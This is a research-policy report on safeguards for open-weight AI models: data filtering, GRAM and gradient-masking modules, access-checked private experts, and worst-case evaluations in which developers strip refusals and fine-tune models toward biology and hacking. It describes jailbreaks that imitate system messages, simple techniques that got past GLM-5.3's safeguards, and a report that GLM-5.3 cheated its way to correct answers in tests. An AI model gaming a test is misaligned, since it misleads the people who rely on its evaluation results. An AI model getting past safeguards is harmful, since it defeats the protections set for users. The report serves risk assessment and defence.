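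In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this filtering worked, using a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. They fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on some of the viruses that had been filtered out of its training data, but held back one species. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single processor, the model predicted that species' sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data.

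The model had generalised from the held-back virus's close relatives. When the researchers held back a whole genus, a broader group, the model improved only partly in one test and not significantly in another. Therefore, a filter that removes a few named pathogens but leaves their relatives is weak. A broader filter lasts longer but removes more knowledge that biologists could use.

Wei and colleagues also found relevant information in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. They trained a simple statistical model to predict how mutations would affect a virus from Evo 2's internal activations. It did about as well as a model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. Evo 2 may have learned general rules about how genes and proteins work from the organisms left in its training data, and some of those rules also apply to viruses.

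This is a serious weakness in the filter, but it doesn't make Evo 2 a practical tool for designing weapons. Wei, Siegel and Henderson say in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that its predictions about mutations correlate with laboratory results at only about 0.2, far too low for reliable misuse. They examined only one filtered model, and their tests of disease severity covered only influenza. The results also don't carry over directly to language models. A language model that has never read about a particular experiment usually can't work out the result from general principles, while a sequence model can infer a good deal about one virus from its relatives.

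### Why cybersecurity is harder to separate

Filtering works best when the hazardous knowledge consists of specific facts in a small, recognisable part of the training data. Much of the hazardous material in biology is like this, at least for language models. A developer can remove papers on making pathogens more dangerous and still have a model that can explain cells, genetics and evolution.

Computer attacks depend more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to work out what the code does, spot where it might behave unexpectedly and test whether it does, just as a programmer would when fixing a bug. A developer could filter out hacking tutorials and descriptions of known attacks, but a model trained on ordinary source code, manuals and bug reports might still work out how to break into a system. Removing the ordinary material as well would make the model a poor programmer,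 and programming is one of the main uses of these models.

*Deep Ignorance*, DETER and the Anthropic experiment didn't test this, so the contrast between the two fields rests on reasoning and indirect evidence. For example, filtering has been less successful against broad tendencies. In other studies, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not behaviour that needs no such knowledge. Skill at attacking computers, though not a tendency like rudeness, also seems to draw on a very wide range of training text.

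Rathi and Radford identify a related problem. Their classifier flags text that contains knowledge of the unwanted subject, but a model can also get better at that subject by training on text that doesn't mention it. In cybersecurity, such text probably includes much of the code on the internet.

A filter might still make some attacks harder by removing detailed instructions for particular systems. But defenders need to know about those attacks to recognise and repair the damage, and Hugging Face's responders turned to an open-weight model for this kind of help. An agent could also look up many of the missing details, or find them by trial and error, since a computer shows at once whether a command has worked. In a biology laboratory, trial and error can take weeks.

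## Training one model whose hazardous knowledge can be switched off

A developer could filter virology out of the training data for its public model and train a second, unfiltered model for a vaccine laboratory. But each set of abilities would need its own training run, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

A cheaper approach is to train one model that keeps hazardous knowledge in a separate part of its weights. The developer could switch that part on for some users and delete it from the copies it gives away. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic published a method of this kind called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

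### Gradient routing

Ordinary training gives a developer no control over where a model stores what it learns. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error (the weight's gradient) and adjusts the weight to reduce that error. A virology paper can therefore change any weight in the model.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying some gradients by a "mask", a number that depends on what the text is about. In its simplest form, the rule is:

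Change in a weight = −(step size × mask × gradient)

Training on a text updates a weight as usual if the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the mask is 0. If a developer sets the mask to 0 for virology papers in all but one small group of weights, the model can only store what it learns from those papers in that group.

In an early test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. Using only the 5-to-9 half, a second program could redraw the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

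They also found that related knowledge can end up in the same place even if it isn't labeled. In a language model, they routed only the word "California" to one of the model's internal numbers. After training, that number was also associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. It could help because no filter finds all hazardous text.

### How GRAM trains its modules

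A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block that does much of the work on each token. GRAM keeps this block as a "core" and adds several much smaller auxiliary modules beside it, one for each restricted subject. With four subjects, the output of the block is:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the block, E₁ is the core's calculation, and E₂ to E₅ are the calculations of the four modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 (on) or 0 (off). If E₂ belongs to the virology module and only that module is on, the output is E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in). Setting m₂ to 0 leaves only the core.

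Switching off the modules would do little if the core had also learned all the virology. Roland and colleagues therefore control which weights are active and which are updated in each batch. The table gives the settings for their main experiment. "Shared weights" means all weights outside the modules, including the core.

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The shared weights, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Everything that runs |
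| Virology papers | The shared weights and the virology module | The virology module every time; the shared weights in half of the batches |

Attaching a random module during training on some of the general text teaches the model to work equally well with or without a module. Letting the shared weights learn from half of the virology batches improves the model's general abilities and its knowledge of virology when the module is on, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off.

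After training, the developer chooses a capability profile, the set of capabilities switched on in one version of the model. The four modules in the main experiment allow 16 profiles.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by how well it predicts text on that subject. The raw error is hard to interpret because early training reduces it quickly and later training reduces it slowly. They therefore convert it into a compute ratio, using an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

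Compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same error ÷ all the training the ordinary model received

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 12,000 steps. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is then 12,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.6.

This doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology, because much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is general English and science, which the model also learns from other text. For the same reason, even a perfectly filtered model scores above 0. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for the subjects it keeps, and a ratio as low as a filtered model's for the subjects it removes.

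### How GRAM compares with filtering and LoRA

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories, treating four topics, such as alien encounters, as restricted. They compared it with five separately filtered models and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted topic as uncertain as possible. They also tested a simpler method based on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which a developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a small add-on for each restricted topic.

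| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure. Fine-tuning restored almost all of the removed knowledge in the unlearned model, but much less in the others. The LoRA model scored lowest on removed topics, partly because it was worse at stories in general.

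The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in equal parts. Lisp, though not dangerous, stood in for specialised code that a company might want to keep private.

GRAM again matched filtering closely. With the virology module on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five profiles: general knowledge alone, and general knowledge plus each of the four subjects. GRAM produced all five with one-fifth of the compute. Its modules added about a quarter to the number of weights the developer has to store, whereas five filtered models need five times as many.

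LoRA did about as well as GRAM with the same amount of training, including at resisting fine-tuning. It also has an advantage for an open-weight release, because the frozen model underneath the add-ons is a filtered model that never trains on labelled virology papers, while GRAM's shared weights learn from half of the batches of those papers.

GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were switched on at once. Its virology score stayed about the same when the other three modules were also on, while LoRA's scores generally fell when its add-ons were combined. This would matter to a government laboratory that works on both viruses and nuclear material. Roland and colleagues also warn that their experiment favoured LoRA, because small add-ons may not have room for much more specialist text than the experiment used. Still, these results give a developer with accurate labels and only one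 subject to restrict little reason to choose GRAM over LoRA, which is simpler.

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. All three removed more of the unwanted subjects as the models grew, probably because a small model spends most of its training learning general language and so has little specialist knowledge to lose. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in the training procedure.

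### When half of the labels are missing

GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. With filtering and LoRA, all the unlabelled text was treated as general, so the model learned whatever virology it contained. For GRAM, the researchers added a rule that the core and every module run and learn whenever a batch's subject is unknown.

In models with 400 million weights, GRAM's compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. It lost little general ability, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Absorption probably explains this. Once labelled papers have made one module good at virology, that module also does most of the learning from unlabelled virology papers, so deleting it removes what was learned from both.

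A developer could use this result to cope with an unreliable filter, but only by treating doubtful documents as unlabelled. If the filter confidently labels a virology paper as general text, GRAM trains the shared weights on it. The test also left half of every subject unlabelled, whereas a real filter is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may resemble the labelled ones less and so be harder for the module to absorb.

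### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) described an earlier, related method called selective gradient masking. GRAM adds new modules to a model, whereas this method reserves a small part of the existing structure for one unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as that subject, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text whose subject is uncertain trains all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

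Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient normally and then discards those for the shared weights. The earlier form of gradient routing instead blocked gradients as they passed backwards through the network, which disturbed the learning of other weights and still let some unwanted knowledge into the shared ones.

Shilov and colleagues tested how much unlabelled material leaks into the shared weights. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

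For a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first three columns of figures show how much less computing an ordinary model would need to match each model, so a higher number means less knowledge. A negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one. The last column shows how much biology text it took to restore the ordinary model's performance on biology.

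| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking resisted fine-tuning as well as the strict filter did, and it kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. A model unlearned with RMU regained the lost knowledge after only 13 million tokens of fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues also compared models that started with equal general knowledge. The masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first, though the two later converged. Its faster start suggests that some of its biology knowledge was only superficially hidden.

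These percentages aren't comparable with GRAM's compute ratios, because the two studies used different models, data and ways of converting error into computing.

The method is less useful to a developer who wants to keep a specialist version. With the standard settings, the complete model was poor at biology even with the reserved weights in place, with a penalty of 85%, so a laboratory would gain little from access to the biology component. A looser setting cut the penalty to 30%, but removing the weights then left slightly more biology knowledge behind than filtering did.

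### Switching experts on for each request

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains many small modules, or experts, and a learned router chooses a few of them for each token. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, August 2026) adds a private set of experts to a finished model of this kind and leaves the original weights frozen. Before the router chooses, the service checks the user's authorisation in its own records. An unauthorised request can reach only the public experts, whatever the user types.

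They tested this with requests designed to get around the check, for example by imitating a system message or supplying faulty authorisation data. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the service should have denied access. When they put a similar check on a LoRA add-on, parts of the add-on still ran a few times after the check denied access.

Huang and Singh trained the private experts in software tool use rather than hazardous knowledge. On one test the experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72%, but on another they made almost no difference. The design could enforce a provider's access decisions, but the original model keeps everything it already knew, so the design doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from the public version. It also relies on attackers being unable to change the weights or the program that runs them, and anyone who downloads a model can change both.

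### Three releases from one training run

Suppose a developer uses GRAM to train a model with one virology module and wants to offer it in three ways.

| Release | Virology module | What someone would need to misuse its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Stored by the provider but switched off | A way to make the provider's system switch it on, or a stolen copy of the weights |
| Service for a verified laboratory | Switched on | Access through the laboratory's account |
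| Downloadable weights | Deleted | Virology text and computing power to teach the subject again |

A jailbreak might get the public version of the model to answer, but that version would not contain the module. This is better than giving every user the complete model behind different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The provider still has to decide which laboratories qualify for the module and monitor how they use it.

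The developer must delete the module from the downloadable version, not just set its switch to 0, because anyone who received the module with the weights could turn it back up without any training. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module up smoothly restores the model's knowledge of the subject to the level of an ordinary model.

Like a filtered model, the two versions without the module would need training to refuse questions about the missing subject, because they may otherwise make up something plausible. In the children's stories, Roland and colleagues gave a model the opening of a story about a strange whirring sound. The model continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots in a field when it was off.

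AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company that helped develop the method, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The three-release plan also has a commercial drawback, since the downloadable version would give competitors most of the developer's best model.

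### Limits of the evidence

The GRAM experiments simulated a weak attacker. To test whether fine-tuning would restore knowledge of a removed subject, Roland and colleagues trained each model on about half a million tokens of text, roughly four or five books, repeating the text up to 200 times.

The attacker also had the same amount of text, half a million tokens, at every model size. That was about a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's full training data, but only about 0.2% of that in the largest model's. Larger models may therefore have seemed more resistant partly because the attack was smaller relative to their training data. A determined group would probably collect more text to attack a more valuable model.

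All these GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. Prediction usually improves along with performance on real tasks, but nobody asked these models to troubleshoot an experiment or find a software flaw. This matters for the cybersecurity module because it learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while ordinary program code went into the general training data. Removing the module makes the model worse at predicting such papers, but may weaken its ability to break into a computer much less, since that depends heavily on understanding code.

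Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap too much. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same understanding of how cells respond to a virus, the developer has to put that knowledge either in the core, where everyone can use it, or in the module, where the public loses access to it. Even an accurate switch leaves the developer with that choice, and it doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

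None of the GRAM models went through post-training, so nobody knows whether turning one into a chatbot would weaken the separation between its core and its modules. Post-training changes weights throughout a model, and example answers about biology could teach the core some of what the developer had confined to a module. The largest model had 5 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, both well short of a leading commercial system. Building GRAM into production training would take considerable engineering work, which Roland and colleagues say leading developers may prefer to avoid.

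## Testing an open-weight model in the form an attacker could give it

The simulated attacker in the GRAM experiments had only about half a million tokens of text, but someone who downloads a real model can remove its refusals, train it on a subject it knows poorly, connect it to a search engine and let it attempt the same task hundreds of times. A developer that publishes weights therefore also releases every version that other people can cheaply make from them. A safety test should cover the most dangerous of those versions, even though the developer never built it.

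Developers have often tested only the model they ship, by giving it dangerous requests and counting the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, shows how misleading this can be. The released model scored 0 on questions about planning a biological attack because it refused to answer them. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the human expert level of about 20%.

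Jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into answering, have the same limitation. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. That finding is useful to a company offering the model as a service, but CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

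### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI's study, done before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, appears to be the first full example of a developer testing the most harmful version of its model that others could make. OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its own most effective training methods.

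The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. Later tests therefore measured what the model could do, including tasks it had originally learned to refuse.

For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions. They also had it look for errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols, because early tests showed the first model was furthest behind experts at this task. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, along with five simulated networks.

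In biology, the researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which hardly ever refused those tasks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields.

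| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on SecureBio's four tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, sometimes by very little | Not tested |
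| Hardest task | Still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols | No model completed a simulated network without hints |

The cybersecurity training did so little partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. Browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach, and practice on hacking puzzles didn't fix them.

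The study concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't advance them significantly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

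OpenAI considered the release acceptable because gpt-oss was too weak to reach High capability even without its trained refusals, which the researchers had shown an attacker could remove. The margin may have been narrow in biology, since the modified model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and OpenAI was already treating a more recent product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model it was testing. SecureBio's involvement provides some independent evidence about the scores, but OpenAI decided what they meant for the release.

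### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

A developer would find it much harder to make the same argument for the leading open-weight models of 2026. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, from February. It would be difficult to show that a modified version of such a model was weaker than o3, which is no longer hard to match.

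Open-weight models have also begun to complete simulated attacks on whole networks. NIST (2026), the agency that includes CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed one such attack in 1 out of 10 attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in 6 or 7 out of 10. Kimi K3 started with access to the network and faced no active defenders. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss had completed none of the attacks in OpenAI's tests without help, though those tests used different networks.

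The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, a few months apart. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained technical tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 carried out some multistage attacks.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, did so in 56. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from published information about two known flaws. The model worked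 for eight hours, needed 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40 to run.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. The delay seems to have done little to prevent misuse. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic also modified a copy of the model to weaken its refusals, and the modified copy could still do most ordinary tasks.

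Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when people think closed models are safer. But RAND similarly found that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it on cybersecurity.

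Because GLM-5.2 refused nothing, SaferAI's results already include most of what an attacker would gain by removing its refusals. They don't measure how much the model would improve with further training in biology or with better tools, so they are a minimum estimate of what an attacker could get from it.

The unfinished test of Claude Opus 4.7 shows almost nothing about its hacking ability, though it does suggest that the safeguards work against someone who simply asks. To compare the two models' abilities fairly, SaferAI would have needed a version of Claude without safeguards, which only Anthropic could provide. OpenAI didn't have this problem with o3 because it owned the model.

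GLM 5.2 did refuse about a third of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, probably because many of them ask for more dangerous help than SaferAI's tasks, which could also be part of legitimate research.

### How rarely developers test modified versions

Few developers of open-weight models seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most existing tests were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4. They also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

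Some developers may have done more testing than they disclosed, but a hospital choosing a model or a government deciding whether to worry about one can't rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen.

Part of the explanation is that a developer can count refusals in an afternoon, whereas testing a modified model means training it again, perhaps several times. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the computing cost of such tests as a particular obstacle for anyone trying to assess the thousands of models already online. New models appear continually, and because their designs differ, a test written for one may not work on another. Sites that host models already struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules.

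This is a good reason for the original developer to test the model before release. The developer has the hardware and training software, knows what it filtered out of the data, and can still decide not to publish.

### How a larger budget changes the result

A test can include fine-tuning and still be too weak. Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of a model and will release the weights only if an attacker can't raise its score above 45% on a biology test where random guessing scores 25%. These numbers are invented.

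| Attacker's spending on fine-tuning | Score afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% | Pass |
| $1,000 | 40% | Pass |
| $10,000 | 50% | Fail |

If the developer stops testing at $1,000, it can truthfully report that the safeguard resisted fine-tuning, even though an attacker with $10,000 would get past it. In this example, the score rises by 10 points each time spending increases tenfold, so it reaches 45% at about $3,200. Reporting that dollar amount is much more informative than reporting "pass", because a reader can compare it with a particular attacker's budget.

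The safeguard also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of the same training halves every year, the $3,200 attack will cost $1,000 in about 20 months. The model would then fail the test it had passed, even with the same weights.

Even a developer worried only about novices should test the model with the budget of the best-funded person who might share a modified copy. Novices don't have $10,000 to spend on modifying the model themselves, or the skill to spend it well, but they can download a copy that someone else has already modified.

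Studies differ enormously in how much fine-tuning they allow the attacker. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* might have cost $200, while OpenAI assumed a budget at least 5,000 times larger. A claim that a model "resisted fine-tuning" therefore means little without the amount of fine-tuning used in the test.

### Judging a published test

A reader can check six things before relying on a developer's claim that an open-weight model is safe to release. The last column shows how the gpt-oss study did on each.

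| What to check | What to ask | The gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How much could the attacker spend, and what happens at ten times that amount? | Assumed millions of dollars |
| Data | Did the testers use the best material an attacker could find, including anything the developer had filtered out? | Used public and private data but didn't restore the filtered documents |
| Skill | Were the testers at least as good at training models as the attacker would be? | Yes, probably better than most |
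| Tools | Could the model search the web, run software, work with other agents and try again after failing? | Had a browser and a terminal, but no teams of agents |
| Comparison models | Did every model have its refusals removed and get similar tools and training? | Removed refusals from o3 in biology; gave the other open-weight models no extra training |
| Future improvement | Would the result still hold with cheaper computing and better tools? | Warned that later open models could reach High, but didn't estimate when |

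The gap in the data matters most for biology. Filtering had no clear effect on gpt-oss's biology results, but OpenAI didn't try putting the filtered documents back. It acknowledges that further pretraining on them might have improved the model more than the method it used did.

The testers may be more skilled than an attacker. OpenAI notes that assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. If a model stays below a danger threshold even after experts have done their best to push it over, that is strong evidence that a novice couldn't. If it crosses the threshold, the developer still has to work out who else could repeat the experts' work. More people will probably be able to, because AI models are getting better at the programming involved in training other models.

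Testers can easily overlook that an attacker may try more than once, and the number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attack in the threat model. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching for flaws in a program on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

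OpenAI compared a modified gpt-oss with unmodified versions of other open-weight models, so it probably overstated how much dangerous capability gpt-oss added to what was already available. A developer that compared its own unmodified model with modified versions of others would understate this.

Test scores can also overstate a model's hacking ability. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles so the model couldn't look them up. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers in Irregular's tests by cheating. Finding an answer key doesn't show that a model can break into a system, so testers need to read the records of what it did as well as its score.

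Future improvement is the hardest item to test because a developer can't run tools that don't exist yet, but the developer can at least find out why the model fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that when a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, it may lack the technical skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going. Better software around the model might fix the planning problem within months, without any change to the weights. If most of a model's failures are planning failures, a low score today is weak evidence that it will still score low next year.

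## Deciding whether to release the weights

A worst-case test shows how dangerous a model could become once other people have modified it. But publishing that model changes little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and books make possible. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that debates about open weights should focus on marginal risk, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the same approach in a report that July. According to the report's *Public Safety* chapter, no model at the time gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already find on the internet. Later models have given more help than the internet, at least on written tasks.

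Suppose a misuser has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, 3% with the best open-weight model already available, and 4% with a new one. Releasing the new model adds one percentage point, because the existing model already accounts for the other two points above the internet baseline. If the only comparable model is closed, the added risk from release depends on how easily the misuser could get past that model's safeguards. NTIA called for more research on this difference in risk between open and closed models.

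### How small steps add up

Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but judging each release in a series this way can allow small increases in risk to add up to a large one. Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it raises a misuser's chance of success by no more than a quarter over the best open-weight model available. If the chance starts at 0.1%, the first release can raise it to 0.125%. After ten releases that each raise it by the full amount allowed, it is about 0.93%, more than nine times the starting chance. In the invented example about novices and experts, a smaller rise was enough to make novices the greater danger.

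OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss partly on a comparison of this kind. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call it "a moving target" because the models used for comparison keep improving. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. The next developer can cite those models to justify its own release, which later developers can cite in turn.

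A fixed baseline, like the ones in OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds, prevents this drift, but it can overstate how much one developer reduces risk by withholding its weights. If three equally capable models are already online, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody. A developer therefore needs to compare its model with those currently available to see what its own decision changes. Governments still need the fixed baseline to track the combined effect of all developers' decisions.

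### Why irreversibility favours waiting

A developer that publishes weights can't recall them, so it can't correct a mistake after release. Suppose a model will bring $150 million a year in benefits for five years, but there is a 10% chance that it will also cause $1 billion a year in harm. Six months of testing would reveal whether it does.

| Choice | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $250 million |
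| Test for six months, then publish only if the model is safe | About $608 million |
| Offer a closed model now and withdraw it after six months if it is dangerous | About $633 million |

Publishing the weights now looks acceptable on its own because the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, but waiting is much better. By waiting, the developer loses only six months of benefits and avoids the harm altogether. The provider of a closed model has little reason to wait, since it can collect the benefits while it learns and limit the harm to six months.

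With these figures, publishing immediately is the better choice for the open-weight developer only if the chance of danger is below about 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If someone does, the harm happens anyway, and the developer has given up $75 million in benefits without preventing it.

### How long a closed model's restrictions last

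That last assumption is often wrong, because open-weight models follow closed ones quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. For computer attacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

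Later estimates are similar. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) based the estimate in its title on tests of GLM-5.3. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found two recent models to be 93 and 177 days behind.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private tests it uses for comparison may exaggerate the gap, however, if outside companies ran the open models badly. The gap also varies with the task. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes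 a test by the company Vals in which a DeepSeek model completed 73% of its objectives on two simulated networks, while a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved users completed 81%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

If open models continue to lag closed ones by four to seven months, restricting a closed model delays misuse by about that long. Someone planning misuse over several years can wait. The newest capabilities still remain restricted at any given time, and AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to closed models can prepare.

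That lag matters more as closed models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Astra dates from September 2026, so with the same lag, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027.

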